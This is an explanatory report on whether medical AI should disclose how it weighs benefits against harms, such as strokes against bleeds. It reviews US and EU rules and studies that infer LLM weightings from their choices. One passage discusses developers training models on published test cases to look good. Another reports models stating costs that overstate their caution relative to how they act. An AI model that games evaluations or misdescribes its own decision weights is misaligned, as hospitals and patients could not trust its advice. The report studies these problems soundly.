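HTI-1, the most detailed American disclosure rule for medical AI, is about to end. Since January 2025, it has applied to predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, that come with federally certified health-record software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the 31 items that developers had to make available to users. They covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers did not have to disclose the weight of a missed case relative to a false alarm.

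If a sepsis alert's probabilities are accurate, its alert threshold alone would reveal how it weighs benefit against risk. An LLM has no single threshold to report, so revealing its weighting would require something closer to RAISE's tests.

On 26 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised a rule called HTI-5 that abolishes the 31 items, along with a duty to manage the tools' risks. ONC dropped other parts of its original proposal (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*) but kept these changes. In the text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it aims to reduce the burden on developers and encourage competition. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives the expected saving for the whole rule,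 so it is unclear how much of it comes from removing the AI disclosures. The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January 2027. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though a small clinic has little bargaining power.

The FDA regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. US law exempts software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA suggests describing the software's purpose, inputs, logic, data and validation, but does not ask for the weights it gives to outcomes such as strokes and bleeds. A doctor who cannot see those weights cannot review the whole basis for the software's advice.

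The revision also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate. Whether only one option is appropriate can depend on how benefit is weighed against risk. A developer who assumed that one stroke is as bad as three bleeds might see only one appropriate option for a patient with a 2% yearly stroke risk, even though some patients would reasonably refuse the hypothetical stroke drug.

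The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to show that a device's overall benefits outweigh its risks. A manufacturer of AI software could meet this requirement without saying how the software weighs a stroke against a bleed when it advises a patient.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties for developers of AI medical devices that need outside assessment. They must inform the hospitals and clinics that use a device about its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, data. They must also keep a technical file recording what they designed the system to optimise and how much its different parameters matter. For software with a written reward function, such as the sepsis system that earned points only for survival, the file should reveal the weights. For an LLM, a developer might truthfully write that it optimised for raters' approval, which would not show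 how much weight the model gives to strokes. The file goes to assessors and regulators, and the public has no general right to read it. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

| Rule | What developers must or should describe | Does it cover the weighting? |
|---|---|---|
| HTI-1, until HTI-5 takes effect | Purpose, funding, data, risks, performance, monitoring | No |
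| FDA guidance on decision support | Purpose, inputs, logic, data, validation | Only if the developer includes it in the logic |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | The device's own benefits and risks | Not the weighting in its advice |
| EU AI Act | Purpose, accuracy, risks, data and what the system optimises | Partly, in a file that is not public |

Whether American and European device rules apply to a product also depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do. A general chatbot whose manufacturer says it is not for diagnosis or treatment may fall outside the rules, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

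### Would the label work?

A label describes one version of a model, and developers replace versions quickly. Chandak and colleagues call their results "version-specific observations". They tested GPT-5.2, and in the same year Johnson and Gaissmaier tested GPT-5.5 on preventive care. An old label may be worse than none if a hospital relies on it after the model has changed. The remedy is to make the label expire with the version and repeat the test before each release. Once the library of cases exists, repeating the test takes little time, because software can put thousands of cases to a model in a few hours.

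Hospitals also change how a model behaves when they add their own instructions. The hospital and the insurer in RAISE's back pain example could both have bought the same model, with the same label. Testers would therefore need to examine the system as each organisation has set it up. RAISE's paper also supports a logging system called MEDLOG, which would record what an AI system did and in what clinical circumstances. A hospital could use these logs to check whether the advice its patients received was consistent with the label.

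One label may not be enough for a model that works in many specialties. In a first attempt by Basu to collect data for the labels, GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its own advice 4 out of 5 on a heart case but 3 on a cancer case. This is weak evidence, because there was only one case from each specialty and the model rated itself. Still, there is no reason to expect a model that readily prescribes blood thinners to also favour intensive chemotherapy.

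Separate labels for each specialty would solve this, but they would require more work, mostly from doctors. VALUEPRISM's 50 cases took each doctor about an hour. At that rate, having 25 doctors in each of ten specialties review 50 cases would take about 250 hours, not counting any time spent surveying patients or insurers. Testers could start with decisions that are common and sensitive to values, such as those about blood thinners and cancer screening.

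Developers might also train their models to do well on the test. A company that wanted to appear to respect autonomy could train its model on the published cases and leave the model's other advice unchanged. An honest company might train on the cases by accident, since models learn from text on the internet, which would include the library. RAISE suggests replacing the cases regularly. Testers could also keep some cases secret and compare a model's answers on these with its answers on the public ones. A large gap would suggest that the model had learned the test.

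However, secrecy makes the results harder for outsiders to check. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each set of secret cases, with the models' answers, when it is retired. Critics could then look for badly written cases, although they would have to wait.

The most serious problem is that a published weighting may still be a bad one. A hospital could learn from RAISE's label that a model puts preventing harm above autonomy, but not whether that is acceptable. Food labels have the same limitation, and shoppers still use them to choose what to buy. But patients rarely choose their hospital's software, so a label will help them only if the hospital acts on it or a doctor uses it to question the model's advice.

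Disclosure makes some standards possible. Suppose tests showed that a model treated a severe disabling stroke as being as bad as 20 major bleeds. The patients surveyed by Reed and colleagues put the figure at about 1.6 on average, so the developer ought to explain the difference. A regulator could require that explanation without deciding whether the right number is 1.5 or 3. Some behaviour would be wrong under any weights, such as recommending the stroke-prevention drug at a 1% stroke risk but advising against it at 2% for an otherwise identical patient.

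### What an audit record should contain

A label has room for a few results. To check them, an outsider needs a fuller record of the test:

- the exact model version and the date of the test
- every instruction the model received, including any that the hospital added, and settings such as how much randomness the model used
- any tools or documents the model could consult
- the full wording of each case, or a date for publishing it if it is secret
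- the number of times the model answered each case, with every answer
- who else answered the cases, how the testers recruited them and how they divided
- the method and code that turned answers into weights
- the estimated weights, with their uncertainty
- who ran the test and who paid for it

Chandak and colleagues published their cases, the models' raw answers, the doctors' anonymised answers and their code, which covers much of this list.

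The number of repetitions matters because a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If it recommends the feeding tube in nine runs out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Ninety runs out of a hundred would narrow the range to between 82% and 95%. But repetition cannot make up for a shortage of cases, because a thousand answers about one woman with anorexia are little evidence of how the model advises on strokes.

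Uncertainty in the weights also limits what a reader can predict. Suppose an audit finds that a system counts one stroke as 2 major bleeds, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 2.5. For the invented stroke drug, the best estimate of the treatment threshold is a yearly stroke risk of 1.7%, but it could be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.1%. A reader would have good reason to expect the system to recommend treatment at 3% and not at 1%, but could not tell what it would recommend at 1.6%. A label that gave only the figure 2 would hide this uncertainty.

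Even a complete record may be impossible to check if the company has withdrawn the model. An outsider could reanalyse the saved answers but could not ask the model anything new. That would be a serious handicap if a patient had been harmed and a court wanted to know how the model would have treated someone else. Developers could keep old versions available to auditors for a few years after patients stop using them.

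## Can a weighting be recovered from an AI system's choices?

Publishing how many bleeds a system treats as equal to one stroke is useful only if someone can measure that number. A tester can infer the number from the system's recommendations, but only if they know what effects the system assumes the drug has.

Suppose an LLM starts recommending the invented stroke drug at a yearly stroke risk of 1.1%. If the LLM assumes, correctly, that the drug prevents 60% of strokes and adds 2 percentage points of major bleeding, it counts one stroke as three bleeds. If it assumes that the drug adds 4 points, the same threshold means that it counts one stroke as six. In general,

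w = extra bleeding / (share of strokes prevented × threshold),

and the tester knows only the threshold. All of these combinations produce exactly the same advice:

| Extra bleeding the LLM assumes | Strokes it assumes the drug prevents | One stroke counts as (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 60% | 1.5 bleeds |
| 2 points | 60% | 3 bleeds |
| 4 points | 60% | 6 bleeds |
| 2 points | 30% | 6 bleeds |
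| 4 points | 30% | 12 bleeds |

Economists call this an identification problem. Asking the LLM about a thousand more patients would locate the threshold more precisely, but every row of the table would still fit its answers.

Which row is right matters because someone may later correct the LLM's facts. If an LLM with w = 6 were given the true bleeding risk, it would start recommending the drug at a stroke risk of 0.56%. A hospital that was happy with the 1.1% threshold would then have cut it by about half just by giving the software better information.

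Researchers therefore have to measure a model's beliefs separately from its choices. A "belief" here means the probability that a model reports or acts on, and the method works whether or not a model believes things the way a doctor does.

### Asking for the probability and the decision separately

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked an LLM two questions about each patient, in separate conversations. The first asked for the probability that the patient had a particular condition. The second asked whether the LLM could decide if the patient had it, and what it would decide if it had to. If the LLM said it could not decide, they counted that as deferring.

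The method then looks for three costs that would explain the decisions: the cost of a missed case, of a false alarm and of deferring. If the probability of illness is p, the expected costs are:

- for diagnosing the illness, (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm
- for ruling it out, p × the cost of a missed case
- for deferring, the cost of deferral, whatever p is

A consistent decision maker rules an illness out, diagnoses it or defers, whichever has the lowest expected loss. Suppose an LLM rules the illness out when its reported probability is below 10%, diagnoses it above 60% and defers in between. At 60%, diagnosing and deferring must have the same expected loss. A diagnosis there has a 40% chance of being a false alarm, so deferring is 0.4 times as bad as a false alarm. At 10%, ruling out and deferring must have the same expected loss. Ruling out there has a 10% chance of missing a case,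 so a tenth of the loss from a missed case equals 0.4 of the loss from a false alarm. The LLM's choices therefore imply that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

Real models do not switch this cleanly, so Yamin and colleagues used the logit formula from discrete choice experiments to find the costs that made the observed decisions most likely. As in those experiments, only the ratios between the costs are meaningful.

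Yamin and colleagues tried this on four diagnostic tasks. The first was structural heart disease, using records from Columbia University's medical centre, and the second was diabetes or pre-diabetes, using a US health survey. The other two, fever and colic in children, used statistical models that clinicians had specified. They tested the LLMs DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, treating GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning and GPT-5 with very little as separate models.

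To test how well the fitted costs described each model, the researchers worked out which option had the lowest cost for each patient and counted how often the model had chosen it. They did this for three prompts. The ordinary prompt only described the patient. The other two also gave a probability of illness, which was either the model's own estimate from the separate conversation or a reference probability calculated from the data.

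| Model | Description only | With the model's own estimate | With the reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 85% | 91% |

With the ordinary prompt, the fitted costs failed to explain between 18% and 39% of a model's decisions. Some of these failures may come from the measurement rather than the model's decisions. When Yamin and colleagues asked for the same probability repeatedly, the answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. In the example above, a patient with a reported probability of 15% might have got 5% on another try, which would move the patient from "defer" to "rule out".

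The fitted costs also explained more decisions than the costs the models reported when asked, which explained between 24% and 60%. Choices are therefore a better source for the weighting than self-description, at least for these models, all from 2025.

### When a model nearly always defers

A high match can be misleading. In some settings, the models deferred on almost every patient, and the fitted penalty for deferral was close to zero. A rule of "always defer" would match these decisions almost perfectly, but the match would be very weak evidence of how the models weigh a missed case against a false alarm.

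Suppose a model defers on every patient, though their probabilities of disease range from 5% to 95%. This would happen if the model weighted a deferral at less than a twentieth of a false alarm, and a missed case at least as heavily as a false alarm. A tester therefore can't tell from the deferrals whether the model weights a missed case the same as a false alarm or a hundred times more. To estimate that ratio, the tester needs to see the model rule out disease in some patients and diagnose it in others.

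With the ordinary prompt, the best match in the study was 98.6%, for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes. That match may be partly of this kind, and it fell to 83% when the prompt included the reference probability. The prompt's wording may also have encouraged deferral. Its question was whether the model "can" make a decision, which a cautious model could interpret as a question about its certainty, and it left out that deferring has a downside for the patient.

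Adding a probability to the prompt made the models more decisive, so the fitted penalty for deferral rose. This happened even when the model itself had produced the probability. In that case, the number gave the model no new evidence about the patient, but it changed the weighting the model appeared to use.

That makes it harder to separate a model's beliefs from its weights. If the two were independent, a tester could substitute better probabilities, keep the fitted costs the same, and predict how much the model's decisions would improve. Yamin and colleagues tried this, and the predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When they also allowed the costs to change, the correlation rose to 0.75. Giving a model the correct bleeding risk for the stroke drug might therefore change how many bleeds it treats as equivalent to one stroke, as well as its estimate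 of the harm.

It also means that the near-perfect matches in the last two columns do not describe what most patients get, because a patient who types in a list of symptoms does not supply a probability. For a hospital system that calculates a risk score and passes it to an LLM, those two columns are the relevant ones.

### Could the reported probabilities be wrong?

The method depends on the reported probabilities being close to the ones that guide the model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues checked this in several ways:

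- They added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average. The median fitted ratios for the ordinary prompt changed by at most 2.5%.
- They asked for each probability five times and used the average. The ratios changed by less than 2%.
- They told the models the costs of each error before asking for the probability. The results were similar for most models but moved noticeably for Llama 4 Scout.

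These checks are good for random error but weaker against a consistent bias, which averaging does not remove. Suppose a model switches from "not ill" to "ill" at a reported probability of 10%. It seems to weight a missed case as heavily as nine false alarms. But if the probability that guides its decision is always half of what it reports, its real threshold is 5%, and it weights a missed case as heavily as 19 false alarms.

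Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the reported probability leaves anything out. They trained a program to predict a model's decision from its reported probability, then added whether the patient really had the condition as a second input. If the second input improves the prediction, the model's decision must have used evidence that its reported probability missed. For three of the four models, the ordinary question about probability did better on this test than the version that mentioned costs. But a model that always acted on half its reported probability would also pass, because the program could learn to allow for the halving. So the fitted ratios are probably precise, but nobody can yet be sure that they are centred on the right value.

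### VALUEPRISM

Chandak and colleagues set out to recover a different kind of weight, the weight given to each of four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice (treating patients and the public fairly). Each of their 50 VALUEPRISM dilemmas offers two medically reasonable options that favour different principles. In one, a doctor has to decide whether to hold someone in a psychiatric emergency against their will. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

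GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from published ones, and doctors reviewed 110 of them. They rejected 60, often because the answer depended more on medical evidence than on values, and edited nearly half of those they kept. Each option has a tag for each of four principles, worth +1 if the option promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting one option's tags from the other's gives four numbers that show how the options differ on each principle.

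Chandak and colleagues gave every case ten times to each of 12 LLMs and once to each of 25 American doctors. They then used a logit model to estimate how strongly each of the four numbers influenced a decision maker's choices. They converted the four estimates into shares that add up to 100% to make them easier to compare.

The LLMs usually repeated their answers when asked the same question ten times. Eleven of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The doctors were far more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The models were no less consistent on the cases that split the doctors. A patient who asked a model the same question ten times therefore could not tell from the answers that doctors disagree.

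| Share of weight | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 doctors, votes pooled | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 13% | 16% | 32% | 39% |
| Grok 4 | 8% | 43% | 9% | 40% |
| Kimi K2 | 7% | 59% | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the closest to the pooled doctors. The last four models in the table were further from them than 95% of individual doctors were, and gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight. All 12 models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled doctors did. Individual doctors ranged from 17% to 81%, although each estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 answers.

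The conversion to shares exaggerates differences, so the 44% and 6% for autonomy do not mean that doctors cared about it seven times as much as GPT-5.2 did. The fitted weights can be worked back from the published shares and used to predict choices in a dilemma where one option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, the other does the reverse, and nothing else differs. They predict that 56% of doctors would choose the first option and that GPT-5.2 would choose it in about 22% of such dilemmas, which is still a large gap.

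### How well do the profiles hold up?

Rewording a case made little difference to the models' choices. Chandak and colleagues tested three models after paraphrasing the sentences that carried the ethical content, changing up to all of the words. On average, fewer than 9% of answers differed from a model's usual choice, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original wording and 23% when they reversed the content, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment. The models also remained consistent when the prompt no longer told them to choose, and still recommended one of the two options 99% of the time.

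The tags are a more serious weakness. Eight doctors retagged the cases without seeing the original tags, and any two of them agreed only 59% of the time. They usually disagreed about whether an option affected a principle at all, and much less often about the direction of the effect. Chandak and colleagues then recalculated the profiles, replacing an original tag only if most of the doctors who had reviewed it chose a different one. This changed fewer than 10% of the tags, but the principle with the most weight stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two.

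Comparisons with the doctors were more robust. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still the closest to the pooled doctors, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro the furthest away. VALUEPRISM therefore provides reasonable evidence that a model's priorities are unusual, but weaker evidence about which principle it weights most. That evidence is too weak to support a "Values In the Model" label that ranks the four principles.

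The tags raise the same problem as beliefs do in the stroke example, because the method assumes that everyone sees the same things at stake in a case. If a model treats an involuntary hold as likely to prevent a suicide and a doctor considers it useless, they may choose differently even if they give autonomy equal weight. Chandak and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing cases in which the medical facts should not decide the matter, but the method does not separately measure the outcomes each model predicts.

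Each profile also describes a particular version of a model. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it gave autonomy 12% of the weight, twice as much as GPT-5.2 did. The two versions' usual recommendations differed in six of the 50 cases. GPT-5.2 had been the furthest outside the range of the individual doctors, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell just inside it.

Most importantly for weighing benefit against risk, these weights apply to ethical principles, not clinical outcomes. An option that prevents one stroke and an option that prevents twelve both get +1 for beneficence, because the tags don't record how large a benefit or harm is. So even if preventing strokes is treated as beneficence and avoiding bleeds as nonmaleficence, GPT-5.2's weights of 68% and 12% don't show that it counts a stroke as more than five bleeds.

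### Choice experiments with chatbots as the participants

A discrete choice experiment gives rates of exchange because its options differ by stated amounts. In *How AI Chatbots Choose Medical Solutions*, Yi, He and colleagues (2026) ran one on six chatbots, repeating it 150 times. The options differed in seven ways, including diagnostic accuracy, empathy, privacy, response time and cost. ChatGPT put the most emphasis on cost and Gemini on accurate diagnosis, while Grok and DeepSeek favoured good communication and emotional support. Response time and privacy mattered less overall.

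The experiment shows that the method can distinguish between chatbots, but the weights it estimates are for qualities of medical advice, such as accuracy and empathy. We can't infer from a chatbot's preference for accurate over empathetic advice whether it would consider a stroke as bad as one bleed or as bad as ten. The 150 repetitions with one chatbot make the estimate for that chatbot more precise, but they don't add different points of view as 150 patients would.

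An experiment outside medicine shows more clearly what can go wrong. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Reusens, Goethals and colleagues had LLMs choose a hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs, with rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. They used the choices to calculate how much more a model would pay for each feature.

Three large models gave results that made economic sense, but four smaller ones tended to pick whichever room came first, and some made choices that appeared to favor higher prices. The medical equivalent would be a model whose choices appeared to favor more bleeding. A tester who saw this should conclude that the experiment had failed to find a weighting, not that the model had a strange one.

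Even a large model's weighting of a feature depended on how much the prompt said about it. Llama 3.3 70B's choices implied that access to the hotel's club was worth about HK$1,874 a night when the prompt explained that this included breakfast and evening cocktails, but only HK$864 without the explanation. The difference is partly reasonable, since a club with breakfast is worth more than one that might not offer any. But Reusens and colleagues warn that a seller could influence a model's choices by describing some features at greater length.

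The same could happen with the stroke drug. A prompt that called one outcome "a major bleed" and the other "a stroke, which can cause paralysis, loss of speech and long-term dependence" would probably produce a higher w than a prompt that described both briefly. A tester should describe the two outcomes in similar detail and report the exact wording.

Reusens and colleagues also ran into the problem that constant deferral causes. When they told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was a student on a tight budget, it chose the cheaper room every time. They could not estimate how much it would pay for a view, because no view in the experiment changed its choice. Tests using the stroke drug likewise need some patients for whom the model recommends treatment and some for whom it does not.

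### Is there a stable weighting to find?

Some researchers doubt that LLMs have stable weights. Much of the argument concerns work by Mazeika and colleagues, who had 23 LLMs choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. They concluded that LLMs develop coherent values as they get larger, including fairly fixed rates of exchange between outcomes. They found, for example, that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others.

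In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries when a four-point scale forced it to pick a side, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when a five-point scale offered that as the midpoint. The researchers concluded that the apparent values were largely a product of how the question was asked.

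Neither experiment can show whether the forced choice revealed a leaning that would not otherwise appear in GPT-4o's answers, but for medicine this may not matter. A triage system that has to put one of two patients first cannot answer "no preference", so the forced version is the right test for it. A chatbot can tell a patient to ask their doctor, so a test that rules out this answer would measure a weighting the patient never encounters.

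Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models of the time a set of survey questions about social attitudes. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In another test, the models rated job applications differently when they had to give reasons first. Khan and colleagues say, however, that stable preferences may exist in specific circumstances, and that surveys of LLMs are not fundamentally invalid.

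Another objection is that a model's answers may contradict one another. If a model treats a stroke as equal to three major bleeds, and a major bleed as equal to ten minor ones, it should treat a stroke as equal to 30 minor bleeds. If its answer is 12, no single set of weights can reproduce its answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, looked for contradictions of this general kind in six LLMs, using questions such as how much a person would pay for a flight, a flat or a hotel room, and found large and persistent ones. But those models were giving numbers and judging another person's preferences, and a model could be bad at both and still choose consistently between treatments.

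Other evidence is much more favourable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices on religions, animals, countries and policies, then used them to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were 94% accurate on average and at least 89% accurate for every model and topic.

Both sides can be right, because a test can predict most choices without measuring the weights well. For example, one version of an LLM might count a stroke as two bleeds and another might count it as five. The first recommends the stroke drug above a yearly stroke risk of 1.7%, and the second above 0.7%. If the test patients' risks are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, the two versions give the same advice to 90% of them. A tester who concluded that w was 2 when it was really 5 would still predict nine out of ten recommendations correctly.

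*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Five LLMs chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and animals saved, either in answer to a bare question or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of the outcomes hardly changed between these settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed a lot. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five settings was about 2.5 times the lowest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 3.7 times, the largest gap among the five models.

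If strokes and bleeds behaved like the median pair, a model might count one stroke as two bleeds in one setting and as nearly five in another. Trhlik and colleagues did not test medical settings, so the shift in medicine could be smaller. They found that choices were more stable when they had a firmer factual basis, which might help in medicine, but less stable when they concerned human life.

The wording of the question mattered much less than the task. In a related experiment on countries, changing the task significantly changed Llama 3.3 70B's preferences in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10%. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) also found that wording had a limited effect when nine open-weight models chose flights, restaurants and products. Each model's top choices stabilised quickly under repeated questioning, and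 the results depended more on the model than on the wording of the prompt.

This partly answers Khan and colleagues, since models would not differ from one another so consistently if the results were mostly noise from the format. But Huang and Diggans varied the phrasing and the order of the options, which are smaller changes than adding a neutral answer or giving the model a different job. Overall, the evidence suggests that a weighting depends on both the model and the task, and that the bare questions researchers usually ask are only one such task. Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question was often an outlier among their five settings, so it is a poor choice for estimating a typical figure.

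### What would settle the question

Correctly recovered weights should predict choices that were not used to estimate them. Yamin and colleagues measured the match on the same patients they had used to fit the costs. Because they fitted so few costs, this probably inflated the match only slightly, but the match does not show that the same costs would apply to another disease. VALUEPRISM's profiles likewise describe the 50 cases used to produce them. The 94% accuracy on new choices came from a study of topics such as religions and animals.

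A better test for the stroke drug would first state the drug's effects in the prompt and find the LLM's treatment threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.1%, which gives w = 3 if the LLM uses the stated effects. The tester would then change the stated bleeding risk and predict each new threshold before asking the LLM.

| Stated extra bleeding | Predicted threshold if w = 3 | Threshold if the LLM ignores the stated figure |
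|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.56% | 1.1% |
| 2 points | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 points | 2.2% | 1.1% |

If an LLM's threshold stayed at 1.1%, the LLM would not be weighing strokes against bleeds. It might be repeating a treatment guideline from its training data, and the w of 3 would not reflect a real weighting. If the threshold moved as predicted, the tester would have evidence of a real trade-off. If it moved only part of the way, the LLM might be mixing the stated figures with its own estimates, and asking for those estimates separately would help to explain why the threshold moved less than predicted.

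The test patients should be close to the predicted threshold, because those far from it would get the same advice under almost any weights. For w = 3, patients at 0.9% and 1.3% are much more informative than patients at 0.1% and 8%. The tester should also check whether the weights predict the system's advice better than a simple rule does, such as "always refer to a doctor".

The last step is to repeat the test in the formats that patients and doctors use. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, which would stop a tester from trying several formats and publishing only the most convenient result. If w were 3 when a patient asked in a chat, and 1.5 when a doctor had the same LLM draft a treatment plan, the thresholds would be 1.1% and 2.2%. A patient with a 1.5% risk of stroke would then get opposite advice depending on who had asked. An auditor would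 have to publish both values of w and state which setting each came from.

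## Do the weights a model states match the weights it acts on?

Recovering a weighting from a model's choices takes many carefully designed cases and a separate measurement of the model's beliefs. An audit would take far less work if it could rely on the model's answer to a single question, such as how many bleeds it counts as equal to one stroke. So far these answers are usually unreliable, although some experiments show that training can make them more reliable.

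### Asking a model for its costs

Yamin and colleagues asked four models how much weight they give a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral, first for each condition in general and then for specific patients. They compared these stated weights with the weights fitted to the same models' diagnoses. The table shows the share of each model's decisions that each set of weights explains.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the specific patient | Costs fitted to decisions |
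|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

The models mostly overstated how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, which made them look more cautious than they were. Suppose a model states that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm but acts as if it were four times as bad. If the model can't defer, its stated weights imply diagnosing the illness whenever the probability is above 9%, but it does so only above 20%. A patient with a 15% probability who had read the stated weights would expect a diagnosis and get an all-clear.

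The size of the gap in the table is less certain than it looks. Yamin and colleagues scored the fitted costs on the same patients they had used to fit them, so those costs partly reflect chance patterns in the decisions. This small advantage could hardly explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but it could easily explain Llama's one-point gap between the fitted costs and those it stated for specific patients.

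The fitted costs matched more decisions than the model's general answers did in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and condition. The other three were Llama on colic and fever, and GPT-5 with high reasoning on colic. Llama's general answers matched 66% of its decisions on colic and 64% on fever, while its fitted costs matched 60% on each. For GPT-5, the stated costs did only slightly better. Stated costs can do better because the fitting procedure picks the costs that make the whole set of decisions most probable, and these don't always match the most decisions exactly.

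Much of the overall gap comes from diabetes, where GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a match of 0% for its stated costs and 99% for its fitted ones. A model would produce such a result if it stated that a deferral is as bad as a false alarm but then deferred on every patient. Under those stated costs, diagnosing would always have a lower expected cost than deferring, because a diagnosis has some chance of being right, so the stated costs would match none of the model's decisions. Without diabetes, the average match for costs stated in general rises from 45% to 50% and the average for fitted costs falls from 73% to 68%, which reduces the gap from 28 points to 18.

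The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Yamin and colleagues asked what the relative costs "should be" for a system that helps with diagnosis, not which costs the model had used. The model's answer could therefore differ from the costs it acted on without misreporting them. They also described deferral as sending the patient for further testing when they asked about costs, but when they asked for decisions, they only asked whether the model could decide. A model might reasonably give these two kinds of deferral different costs.

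The results therefore show that the weights a model recommends are a poor guide to what it does. The results are weaker evidence that a model cannot describe its own weighting when asked directly. But a hospital that asks a vendor's chatbot how it weighs missed cases against false alarms may well get the weights it recommends, and would be wrong to assume that the chatbot's advice follows them.

### Why a balanced explanation proves little

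A reader could look at the reasons a model gives with its advice instead of asking it for numbers. Chandak and colleagues analysed the explanations that 12 models wrote for the VALUEPRISM dilemmas. They excluded sentences that only restated the case and had another LLM label the rest by which of the four ethical principles each discussed.

Their coverage score measures how many of the principles at stake an answer mentions, counting the two sides of the dilemma equally. The case about holding a psychiatric patient sets beneficence and nonmaleficence against autonomy and justice. An answer that mentions all of them except justice covers all of one side and half of the other, so it scores 0.75. The average across models and cases was 0.86. Two reviewers checked 1,119 sentences and found the labels justified only about 86% of the time. Unjustified labels can inflate coverage, so the true average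 may be somewhat lower. Missing labels would lower the measured score, but the reviewers did not look for them.

A second score measures emphasis, based on how much of an answer discusses each principle. It averaged 0.61. Chandak and colleagues suggest that models may give more space to the side they choose. This seems plausible, but the average alone can't establish it, because 0.61 could come from 0.61 on both sides or from 0.90 on the chosen side and 0.32 on the other. The models' answers are public, so someone could check by calculating the score separately for the chosen and rejected options.

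A patient who reads a careful account of both sides might assume the decision was close, even though the model would almost always make the same recommendation if asked again.

Consistency alone does not make the explanation dishonest. A doctor who counts a stroke as 1.7 bleeds will always recommend the invented stroke drug at a yearly stroke risk of 2%, and can truthfully call it a close decision. But a doctor who counts a stroke as ten bleeds could write the same paragraph, explaining that the drug prevents strokes, that it can cause serious bleeding, and that both effects matter. Mentioning two outcomes doesn't show how much of one it would take to outweigh the other.

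Coverage is not a good measure of weight. In the VALUEPRISM results, coverage was high for all the models, though their fitted weights on autonomy differed widely. The amount of space given to a consideration is not a good measure either. A doctor may need four sentences to explain an unfamiliar side effect and only one to say that the patient will probably die without treatment.

A more informative explanation would include the point at which the advice would change. If a model wrote, "I would advise against this drug if your yearly stroke risk were below 1.5%," a reader who accepted the drug's stated effects could calculate that the model treats one stroke as about as bad as 2.2 bleeds.

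### Training known weights into a model

Chandak and colleagues cite three studies of social values in which LLMs' choices also conflicted with the values they stated. But these comparisons are hard to interpret, because a statement such as "fairness matters" is compatible with almost any choice, and because the weights fitted to a model's choices may be wrong.

Agreement between a model's stated weights and its actions can also mislead. Most people would say that missing a serious heart condition is worse than a false alarm, and most models probably act accordingly. A model could therefore describe its own priorities correctly by repeating common sense, without any information about its own decisions.

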